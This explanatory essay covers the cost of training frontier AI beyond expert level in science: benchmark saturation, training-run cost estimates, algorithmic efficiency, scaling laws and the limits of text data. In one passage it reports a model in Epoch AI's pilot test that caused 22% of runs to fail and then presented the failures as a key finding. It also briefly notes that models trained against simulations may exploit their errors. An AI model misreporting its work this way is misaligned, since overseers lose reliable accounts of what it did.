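# The Cost of Moving AI Beyond Expert Level in Science, and Whether Investment Can Sustain It

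## What going beyond the expert level means, and what is paid for

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build them by running very large computations on text, computer code and practice problems. By late 2026 the best of these models could answer most of the hard scientific questions that specialists had written to test them. But a scientist's job is to find out things that nobody knows yet, and it is unclear how far today's methods can take AI models toward doing that. How much would it cost to build AI that goes beyond what scientists know, and can anyone keep paying for it?

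Expert level means the performance of trained specialists on tasks in their own field. Going beyond it means producing correct results that no specialist yet has. Speed and breadth do not count. A model that answers graduate questions in chemistry, law and Hebrew grammar within a minute does something no single person can do, but some specialist already has the answer to each question. Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, uses a similar standard in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He asked whether Anthropic's newest model matched most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, and answered "almost". That standard leaves out work in the physical world, which is a large omission for science.

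People often run together three abilities here, and money spent on one does not necessarily buy the others.

One sense of going beyond the expert level is answering questions that experts can already answer. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 such questions collected from specialists. One asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The person who wrote that question knew the answer, though few others would.

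Doing a scientist's work is a different task, which includes choosing a question, designing a study, noticing when the study has gone wrong and deciding what the results mean. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, asked models to carry out a pilot experiment of the kind its own staff run. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low for the systems it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the systems' abilities.

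Going beyond the expert level can also mean finding results that no one has found before. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, the Anthropic model that Mollick tried, solved two open problems in theoretical physics. AI models have also produced many new results in mathematics.

A model can have one of these abilities and lack another. Within a few weeks in autumn 2026, leading models solved open problems in physics but also misread a botched pilot study. A model can solve a precisely stated physics problem without being able to judge which problems are worth solving. Only finding new results counts as going beyond the expert level. The ability to do a scientist's work still affects the cost, because as long as models are poor at it, human experts must be paid to choose the problems and judge the output.

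### Where models stood in late 2026

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam show the change well. Nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions, and the organisers rejected any that the leading models of the time could answer, which made low early scores likely. In January 2025 OpenAI's o1 got 8.0% right. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives a score of 74.2% for the model, which was released in November 2026. The comparison somewhat favours Fable 5.2 because it used tools and o1 did not, but tools cannot explain most of the ninefold rise.

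Other tests have become saturated, meaning that leading models score too high for the tests to tell them apart. In September 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from its main index for this reason. A month later, in version 5 of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced Humanity's Last Exam with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. Mathematics scores also have little room left to rise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for that model, reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of problems that Epoch AI assembled with professional mathematicians.

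Terminal-Bench-Science comes closer to research practice. A model carries out 70 scientific tasks in five domains by typing commands and running programs, and an automatic test suite passes or fails each result. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, up from 52.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

Scores fall when the task is a whole piece of work and the grader applies an employer's standards. In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the points on which Epoch would judge an employee. Hong and colleagues warn that this does not mean the models are two-thirds of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier points, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every submission had it come from a person. Newer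 models were tested in November, and none of the six met the employee standard, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a similar weakness when it updated its measurements of what models can do in AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). One task asked models to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam examines how long a task models can finish with 80% success. Naam calculates that estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 times the figure from OpenAI's internal use and 41 times the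 figure from Google's.

This evidence is limited, because Epoch's test covers only 11 desk tasks at one small organisation, and none of them involves a laboratory. The shortfall may also be temporary. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects that an AI completes to a professional standard. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* reports that the best agent completed 2.5% at the index's launch in late 2025 and still under 5% by mid-2026. Anthropic lists 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and 41.3% for Fable 5.2. However, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in such tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not imply that AI could take over a whole profession.

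### Why an answer key cannot measure progress past experts

Question sets score a model by comparing its responses with reference answers. For Humanity's Last Exam, a second AI model made this comparison, using answers supplied by the question writers. A score of 100%, the maximum, means complete agreement with those writers, and the exam gives no extra credit for knowledge beyond theirs.

A model that is right where the field is wrong can even lose marks. Suppose that 3% of the answers in a key are wrong because the field is mistaken. A model with perfect knowledge would then score 97%, while a model that had learned the field's errors along with its correct answers could score 100%. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore mean a more conventional model rather than a better one. Keys do contain errors. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam held a public review to catch them,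 and Artificial Analysis revised ambiguous and erroneous questions in another of its tests in October 2026.

Writing harder questions only postpones the problem, because somebody must still know the answers. Phan and colleagues required every question to have a known solution and excluded open-ended ones. They wrote that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions but would not by itself suggest that a model can do research autonomously.

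Measuring progress beyond the expert level requires questions with no known answer and a way to check the answers proposed. For example, a program can check a proof of a previously unproved theorem line by line, and a laboratory can make a new material and measure whether it conducts electricity as predicted. The natural score is the number of confirmed results, perhaps weighted by importance, though people will disagree about the weights. Training also requires a way to check answers, because a model can learn from an attempt only if there is some way to tell good attempts from bad ones.

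### How a model learns

Developers train frontier models in two main stages. OpenAI credits advances in both, along with work on alignment, for GPT-6 Astra.

The first stage is pretraining. The model receives a passage of text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then checks which token actually came next and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that token more probable. Nobody has to mark the predictions, because the text already contains the correct token. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, styles of argument and a good deal of science. Its predictions are usually measured by the pretraining loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A lower loss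 means better prediction.

Developers count the work in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. The total for training a model is its training compute. A common rule of thumb puts the training compute of pretraining at

6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens),

since each token costs about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four to work out the adjustment. A model with a trillion parameters, all of them active on every token, would need about 10^26 FLOP to train on 17 trillion tokens. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take more than 3,000 years over this. Fifty thousand such chips, running at full speed without a pause, would take about 23 days.

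Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model makes many attempts at a task, and a verifier scores each one on whether it succeeded. The verifier can be a proof checker, a software test, a simulation or a physical experiment. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely, and the cycle repeats.

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what a person wrote, while reinforcement learning rewards it for what works, even if no person would have tried it. Reinforcement learning is therefore a more direct route past the expert level, but it is limited by the quality of the verifier that checks the model's output. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check solutions, and that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.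 Both difficulties arise in choosing a new research direction.

### What the money buys

Spending on all this goes to chips, power, people and data.

AI developers need chips to do the computation for early experiments, the final training run, the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, and serving customers. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, an AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026.

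The chips need electricity, and the largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt of power, which Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* equates with the consumption of roughly a million American homes.

Spending on people covers the researchers and engineers on the payroll and the outside specialists who write and grade hard problems. Humanity's Last Exam, a test for AI models, offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts to stump the models. About 13,000 questions succeeded and went to expert reviewers, and 2,500 made the final set. Producing training material at the same level takes the same scarce kind of labour.

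Data is the most varied of the four. It includes public web text, licensed text, tasks with verifiers, and measurements from instruments. Its price depends mostly on the source of the training signal, meaning the information that determines how a model changes during training.

A model learning to design proteins that stick to a given virus can learn from published papers on similar proteins. Other people have already paid for that research, so the developer pays mainly for computing. The papers contain only what their authors found, although the model may combine those findings in ways the authors did not. The model can also learn from computer checks, in which a simulation estimates how well each design it proposes fits the virus. Developers can run millions of these checks quickly, but a simulation is an approximation, and a model trained against it may learn to exploit its errors. A proof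 checker does not have this weakness, because the rules of mathematics are fully known.

The model can also learn from experiments, in which someone makes the proteins and measures how strongly they bind. Because the result comes from nature, it can contradict every paper and simulation, which makes experiments the most general way to learn what no scientist yet knows about the physical world. They also add costs that a data centre does not have: materials, instruments, technicians, failed batches and measurements that vary between repeats. Experiments also take time. If a laboratory needs a week to make and measure a batch of proteins, the model gets one round of feedback a week. Extra chips do little to shorten that week, though a bigger laboratory could test more proteins in each batch.

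## What frontier training costs and how fast the cost grows

Developers rarely publish what a training run cost, so most public figures are outside estimates. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates costs in three ways. The first adds the value that chips lose during the run to the electricity bill. The second is the cost of renting the same chips. The third, applied to four well-known models, is the whole cost of development, including staff. For a single model, these estimates can differ by a factor of two or more.

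### How to price a training run

A developer that buys chips still owns them when the run ends, so charging the full purchase price to one model would overstate its cost. Cottier and colleagues charge the run only for the value that the chips lose while it lasts, which accountants call the amortised cost. They start from the price of a chip and add its share of the server and of the network that joins the servers together, which roughly doubles the figure. They then assume that chips lose value at the pace at which newer chips improve, about 28% a year. The hardware cost of the run is approximately

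(value of the chips when the run starts) × (length of the run in years) × 0.32,

where 0.32 is the continuous yearly rate that corresponds to a 28% annual loss. Electricity comes on top. It depends on the power each chip draws, the extra power for cooling and other equipment, the hours of use and the local price.

Suppose a developer pays $400 million for 10,000 chips, or $40,000 each including servers and networking, and starts a 90-day training run a year after the chips came on the market. The chips are worth about $290 million when the run starts, and they lose roughly $23 million of that value during it. If each chip draws 1.3 kilowatts, including overhead, and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, power adds about $3 million. The run therefore costs about $26 million, but the developer had to pay $400 million for the hardware before it could begin.

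The rental method, which is simpler, multiplies chip-hours (the number of chips times the hours each one ran) by the hourly price that cloud companies charge. At $2 per chip-hour, the invented run would cost $43 million. In the real data, rental estimates were about twice as high as amortised ones on average. Cottier and colleagues think the rental figures are too high for frontier models, because large developers own their chips or negotiate private deals.

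Neither method covers the experiments before the final training run or the people who carry them out. The team therefore estimated total development costs for GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B (Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3). To allow for experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning, it multiplied the compute of the final run by a factor between 1.2 and 4. It estimated staff costs from the lists of contributors and from typical pay, with a median of $330,000 a year. With company shares counted as pay, staff made up 29–49% of the total, hardware 47–64% and energy only 2–6%.

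The cost of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, depends on what is counted. The final training run cost about $40 million in hardware value and energy. Hardware for the whole development cost about $90 million, and staff costs were extra. Buying the chips and the equipment around them outright would have cost about $800 million. None of these figures includes the data-centre building or the cost of acquiring training data. Leaving out data costs matters little for a model that learns from public web text, but it would matter a great deal for one that learns from laboratory experiments.

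More recently, Epoch AI calculated that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 246 million hours on H100s, a type of Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. At rental prices of about $2 an hour, that comes to $490 million. The depreciation method, with electricity added, also gives $490 million. But both methods use the same estimate of chip-hours, which rests on xAI's often vague public statements, so their agreement doesn't confirm it. Estimates of the run's carbon emissions differ by about a factor of two. Epoch's is 154,000 tons of carbon dioxide, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 72,816. If the gap comes from the amount of computing rather than from assumptions about the power supply, the cost estimate could be off by a similar factor.

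### How fast the cost has grown

Cottier and colleagues estimated that the amortised cost of the final training run rose by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9) for models that were among the ten most compute-intensive when released. The team's summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), covers 45 such models and a later version of the paper covers 41, but the rate is the same in both. Using rental prices instead gave almost the same growth rate, 2.5× a year. The least certain inputs are the prices of Google's own chips, because Google does not sell them and the team had to estimate what they cost to make. Leaving out the models that used these chips raises the growth rate to about 3× a year.

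Epoch AI's figures of November 2026 are higher. Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total, and training costs are climbing by 3.5× a year. Chip performance per dollar has improved by 1.49× a year since 2023. These rates fit together. The cost of a run is its compute divided by the compute that a dollar buys, so the growth rates divide in the same way:

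5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 3.4.

Some of that agreement is luck, because the rates cover different periods. The compute rate starts in 2020 and the chip rate in 2023, and Epoch gives no starting year for the cost rate. Chip performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips grew to more than half of new spending. The chip rate also averages over all AI chips sold, including those used to serve customers, whereas a developer may train on chips bought a year or two earlier. Dividing instead by the slower improvement that Cottier and colleagues assumed, about 1.38× a year, gives 3.6.

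Much of the gap between 2.4 and 3.5 probably comes from the choice of models. Cottier and colleagues included AI of every type from the mid-2010s to the end of 2023, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero. Epoch's compute rate covers only language models, in a period when companies were investing heavily in them.

The cost of the most expensive known training run has grown more slowly than either rate. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks this record in Epoch's database up to July 2026, when it stood at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. That tenfold rise over three years and four months works out to about 2.0× a year.

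Starting from Grok 4's $490 million in mid-2025, the three rates lead to very different places within three years.

| Growth per year | Mid-2026 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0× | $1.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $3.9 billion |
| 2.4× | $1.2 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.8 billion |
| 3.5× | $1.7 billion | $6.0 billion | $21 billion |

The up-front investment would be far larger than the cost of the run. GPT-4's hardware cost about 20 times the value that its final training run used up. At the same ratio, a $21 billion run would need around $420 billion of hardware, though a longer run on fewer chips would need less. For comparison, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion.

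The growth rates in the table imply a run costing between about $1 billion and $1.7 billion by mid-2026 (first column), but the most expensive run in the database was still in the hundreds of millions. A developer may have carried out a billion-dollar run whose cost outsiders have not been able to estimate. Growth in the cost of final runs may also have slowed, as evidence from inside one developer suggests.

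### The final run beside the rest of the research

Companies spend far more on research computing than the price of a final training run suggests. Epoch AI broke down the 2025 expenses of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The Chinese figures come from documents the companies had to publish when they went public in January 2026. Anthropic's figures are less certain because they come from press reports of its projections near the end of 2025.

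| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research compute | $4.1 billion (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Compute for serving customers | $2.7 billion (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff and everything else | $2.9 billion (30%) | $134 million (43%) | $120 million (38%) |

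Research compute was the largest single item at all three companies. It includes the final training runs, which the breakdown does not list separately. In early 2025, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then its newest model, had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, according to a note that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced. If the figure was $40 million, the run came to about 1% of Anthropic's spending on research compute for 2025.

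The comparison is rough. Some of the work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have taken place in 2024, and Anthropic warned in the same message that later models would be much bigger. Still, 1% is far below the share Cottier and colleagues assumed. Their multiplier of 1.2 to 4 implies that the final run uses 25% to 83% of the compute that goes into a model. They based it mainly on models from 2020 to 2022 and counted only the work that led to each model, whereas a company's yearly research budget also pays for later models and for ideas that never work.

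For a company trying to do something new, the research budget is more relevant than the cost of the final training run. The company has to try many training recipes, mostly at small scale, and pay for those that fail. It could pay for little beyond the final run only if it already knew the right recipe.

### The falling cost of a fixed capability

While spending rises, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls, because researchers find better model designs, training methods and data. Algorithmic efficiency measures this saving. If developers can reach last year's performance with a sixth of the FLOP, efficiency has risen sixfold.

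Ho and colleagues estimated a rate of about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). According to Epoch AI's outline of the approach, the researchers first put the results of many benchmarks on a single scale of capability. The best models gained about 0.6 units a year on this scale, roughly the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The researchers then matched the scores with estimates of each model's training compute and used statistics to separate gains due to extra compute from those due to better software.

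Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.41 units. A fivefold increase, the yearly growth in Epoch's data, would add about 0.28. Models actually improved by 0.6, so better software must account for the remaining 0.32. Getting that much from compute alone would have taken about six times as many operations, so the gain in efficiency is about sixfold.

Cheaper chips add to the saving. Together, annual gains of 6× from efficiency and 1.49× from chips reduce the dollar cost of matching a given run about ninefold each year. At that rate, a developer could match a $490 million run for about $55 million after one year and about $6 million after two.

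Other estimates are higher, some well above tenfold a year when they track the cheapest model that can match an older one. This may be partly because developers who are catching up can copy published methods or train on a stronger model's output. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen 13× a year since 2023 across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The costs of electricity, batteries and DNA sequencing never fell that fast. However, Roodman's figure appears to measure the cost of using AI rather than training it, so it also reflects smaller models and cheaper ways of running them.

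These methods can also miss some progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points to the engineering that keeps chips computing rather than waiting for data, which takes constant work as chips get faster and developers link more of them together. If a company uses the same share of its chips' theoretical speed as it did a year earlier, an outsider sees more compute but no gain in efficiency. Without that engineering, though, the larger run would have wasted more of its chips' time and cost more.

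Errors in the compute estimates are more serious. The statistical analysis divides each year's improvement between compute and software, so overestimating one means underestimating the other. Outsiders had to guess how much compute the leading closed models used.

### What Anthropic disclosed about its compute

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high (Kaplan, 2026). The article also includes Anthropic's pretraining loss curve. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes that the FLOP figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

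An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If training keeps it at 40% of that speed, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours, or roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. Everything Kaplan's figure covers therefore probably cost less than $140 million for most of the Claude models of 2026, which is under a third of the estimate for Grok 4 a year earlier. Newer chips would lower the cost further.

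That is also far below the forecast of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who predicted in April 2024 that developers would spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year and up to ten billion within the following two years. Kaplan's statement does not rule out a run on that scale, since "most" allows exceptions and other companies may have spent more. But advancing the frontier evidently did not require a run that large.

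Outside estimates can go wrong in several ways. Someone who knows how many chips a company has may assume that a large share of them trained one model, when most were being used for experiments and customers. Someone who works backwards from a model's price has to guess its size and the company's profit margin. In the LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov revises a price-based estimate that had put Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the work of some 50,000 H100s. After Kaplan's statement, Nesov halved the number of chips. Part of the revision concerns number formats. A chip can do less precise arithmetic about twice as fast, so two runs with the same FLOP count can differ in cost by a factor of two. Nesov also notes that, given the statement, Anthropic's largest models, those in the Mythos and Fable lines, could still have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

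If outsiders have overestimated the compute of today's frontier models by a factor of four but were right about earlier ones, growth in training compute would fall from 5× to about 4× a year over the six years since 2020, and to about 3.1× a year over the past three. Dividing these rates by the improvement in chips gives cost growth of roughly 2.7× and 2.1× a year, well below 3.5×. The second rate is close to the slow growth in the record cost of a known training run. An error of this size would change the long-term trend fairly little, but it would substantially change the recent trend, which matters more for projections.

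The same error would make software look less important than it is. In the earlier example, if compute grew 3.1× instead of 5×, software would account for more of the yearly improvement, and the estimated efficiency gain would rise from sixfold to more than ninefold a year. Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years.

The factor of four is an assumption, and the statement covers one company. Estimates for xAI use different evidence, and OpenAI and Google may train their models differently. Even so, the $21 billion run projected for mid-2028 now looks like the upper end of the range. Growth of 2.0–2.4× a year, which would put the cost of a run at $4–7 billion by then, fits the recent evidence better.

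### Why the frontier stays expensive

The same performance becomes about nine times cheaper to reach every year, but training costs don't fall because developers keep pursuing better performance. A company that spent $100 million on a run last year can match the result for about $11 million this year, or spend $100 million again and get the equivalent of nine times as much training. Competition pushes it towards the second choice, because rivals will soon be able to offer last year's performance at a low price.

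Anthropic's costs have risen steeply even though its final training runs are cheap. Most of its 2026 models stayed under 10^26 FLOP, yet its total spending on compute and infrastructure grew from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Part of the increase comes from serving customers and part from research. Research makes the final runs cheap by finding changes that save compute, but researchers usually have to test many changes to find one that does. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If AI takes over more of that research, it may increase the number of ideas worth testing and therefore the demand for chips.

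Efficiency gains also come too late for the first developer to reach a given level of capability. The estimates measure how quickly the cost of reaching a level falls once some model has reached it, when other developers know it is possible and often know roughly how to do it. A company that wants its model to produce results no specialist has yet produced cannot wait for another developer to work out how.

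## Why more text may not be enough

Extra money improves a model only if the developer has something to train it on. Frontier models get most of their knowledge from pretraining on text, so developers have needed more and more text as well as chips. People often confuse two claims that could each be true without the other. The first is that text is running out, and the second is that text lacks the information new science needs, however much of it there is.

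### How error falls with more parameters and more text

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, most with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula for how error falls as the inputs grow:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from their runs.

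E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure which name follows "my sister is called". A/N^α is the extra error from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra error from training on a limited amount of text. The exponents α and β set how fast these two errors shrink as the model and the training text grow.

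The constants depend on the text and on the training method. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, fitted them for C4, a large collection of web text. They set the two exponents equal and got α = β ≈ 0.353, with E ≈ 1.87, A ≈ 521 and B ≈ 1,488. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens should then have a loss of

1.87 + 0.078 + 0.077 ≈ 2.02.

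The last two terms add up to 0.155, which is the error a developer can reduce. If the developer makes the model ten times larger but trains it on the same amount of text, the first of these shrinks by a factor of 10^0.353, or about 2.3, from 0.078 to 0.035, while the second stays at 0.077. Ten times the compute removes only 28% of the avoidable error. Another tenfold increase would remove less than half as much as the first, and an infinitely large model would still have the 0.077 of error that comes from too little text.

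The table compares this case with that of a developer who has plenty of text and increases both inputs equally. The figures show avoidable error, meaning loss above E.

| Training compute | Larger model, same text | Larger model and more text |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.155 | 0.155 |
| 10× | 0.112 | 0.104 |
| 100× | 0.093 | 0.069 |
| 1,000× | 0.084 | 0.046 |
| Unlimited | 0.077 | 0 |

The shortage of text hardly matters at first, but by the third tenfold increase the developer without new text has nearly twice the avoidable error of one with unlimited text. Even with unlimited text, halving the avoidable error takes about seven times the parameters and seven times the tokens, or about 50 times the compute.

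Text has to grow with the model because training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so 1% more parameters costs the same as 1% more tokens. Each of these purchases shrinks its own error term by about 0.35%. The developer should therefore spend on whichever term is larger until the two are equal, and from then on increase both together. More generally, the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes with compute C as

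D/N ∝ C^((α−β)/(α+β)),

as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives. Since α and β are nearly equal in practice, the exponent is close to zero and the ratio hardly moves. It is about 20 tokens per parameter.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues had instead recommended using a tenfold increase in compute mostly to make models larger, with 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Developers followed that advice and trained several of the largest models of the time on only about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their recommendation by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an existing model, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests.

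*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula's predictions get worse as a run's compute rises further above that of the runs used to fit it. The test used data points from the original runs, which an earlier replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), had partly reconstructed. The ratio of 20 minimises only the training loss for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a company with many customers may prefer a smaller model trained on far more text, since it costs less to run. That preference further increases the demand for text.

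### How much text there is

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated the stock of public text written by people, and later revised the estimate with figures for 2024. They started with Google's index of about 250 billion web pages. At an average of about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and about four bytes per token, the index holds more than 400 trillion tokens. After they allowed for the uncertainty in each number, their central estimate was 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

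Much of that text is of poor quality. The team judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without much harm to performance, which would leave very roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens. But developers can train on the same text more than once, and after adjusting for this as well, the team estimated an effective stock of around 400 trillion tokens.

When the team made its projection, the largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing by about 2.4× a year. At that rate, developers would reach the limit in about 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032, or slightly earlier if they train small models on extra text.

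Anthropic's disclosure about its compute suggests a later date, at least for Anthropic. A compute-optimal run on 400 trillion tokens would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, or 500 times the 10^26 that most Claude models of 2026 stayed under. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens. At 200, it would need about 58 trillion, which is close to the low end of the estimate for usable web text. A developer that is strict about quality and trains small models on many tokens could therefore already be short of fresh text, while one with looser standards would have several years left. These totals also count all tokens equally, even though a developer can have trillions of tokens of web pages and still run out of good text on a narrow subject such as how ceramics crack.

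### Repeating text and generating more

Muennighoff and colleagues also tested training a model on the same text several times. According to Villalobos and colleagues, they found that either repeating text or adding computer code could make up for the loss of as much as 75% of the text. They estimated that repetition can make a dataset count as 3 to 15 times larger at most. Reaching 15 times would take a very inefficient number of passes, so Villalobos and colleagues used a factor of no more than 5 in their own forecast.

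In the worked example, a fivefold gain would cut the error due to limited text from 0.077 to 0.044, and a fifteenfold gain would cut it to 0.030. A developer with spare chips can therefore reduce this error somewhat without new text, but each repeat pass takes as much compute as training on new text and improves the model less.

Developers can also have models write new training text, called synthetic text. Villalobos and colleagues list this and learning from other kinds of data as ways past the shortage. They estimate that the world's online video is equivalent to 1,350 trillion tokens. Anthropic already uses some of its computing for synthetic text, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article. A model can restate a fact in many ways or write out the steps that a textbook skips, and the next model may learn more from these versions than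 from a single terse original.

A model cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made. If no one knows the temperature at which a particular alloy fails, a model can generate a million pages about the alloy, but every figure for that temperature will be a guess. Training on those guesses could make the next model more confident but no more accurate.

Developers can discard incorrect synthetic text before training if a computer can check it, as it can with proofs. Synthetic text should therefore be much more useful in mathematics and programming than in materials science, where checking it requires an experiment.

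### What published science leaves out

Liam Fedus, who trained as a physicist, helped create ChatGPT and later led OpenAI's post-training team, is a prominent advocate of the view that text lacks what science needs. 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026) recounts in detail the October 2026 podcast in which he explained the argument. He spoke mainly about materials science, where he sees three faults in the published record. Two groups can run the same experiment and reach different conclusions. Papers leave out important details, so "we synthesised this material" can stand for a million choices. And hardly anyone publishes failures, so nearly everything a model reads about appears to have worked.

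These faults cause trouble for a model that learns by prediction. Suppose that 60 papers report that a material becomes superconducting at 90 kelvin and 40 papers report 70. The model achieves the lowest loss by giving the first figure a probability of 60% and the second 40%. Those probabilities correctly forecast what the next paper will report, but they do not establish which figure is right, and neither would another thousand papers that disagree in the same proportions. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, this disagreement belongs to E, the part of the loss that neither a larger model nor more text removes. The model might be able to explain the conflict if the text recorded that one group had cooled its samples more slowly, but papers leave out this kind of detail.

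Missing failures do more damage because they bias the record toward success. If chemists try 100 recipes and publish only the 10 that work, a model trained on the published results has no failures to learn from. It cannot learn what set those 10 apart from the other 90, and it will tend to overrate any new recipe that looks like them.

Old data from outside the journals may not help much either. Fedus's example is a set of physics simulations from twenty years ago. The numbers are almost useless without a record of what the researchers wanted to find out and whether they considered the result a success.

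The argument is stronger for some fields than for others, as Fedus's own example of success shows. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, worked because researchers had spent decades collecting protein structures. So an existing record can be enough if a field has kept it well. A model trained on thousands of papers may also be able to correct for some of the noise, for example by detecting that one group's measurements always come out high. Random errors partly cancel out over many papers, but training on more papers won't recover failed experiments that nobody wrote down.

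Fedus also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. He founded Periodic Labs with Ekin Dogus Cubuk, a materials researcher who had worked at Google DeepMind, and the company raised $300 million in seed funding to build laboratories that would supply the missing data. Periodic and other laboratory companies, such as Lila Sciences, will find it easier to raise money if investors believe that text is exhausted. This doesn't make the argument wrong, and people at companies built on text have said similar things. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, argued in November 2026 that in most fields AI now lacks know-how, working pipelines and experiments rather than intelligence, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). Wang also has some interest in the conclusion, having founded Scale AI, a supplier of training data.

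### Loss on text is still falling

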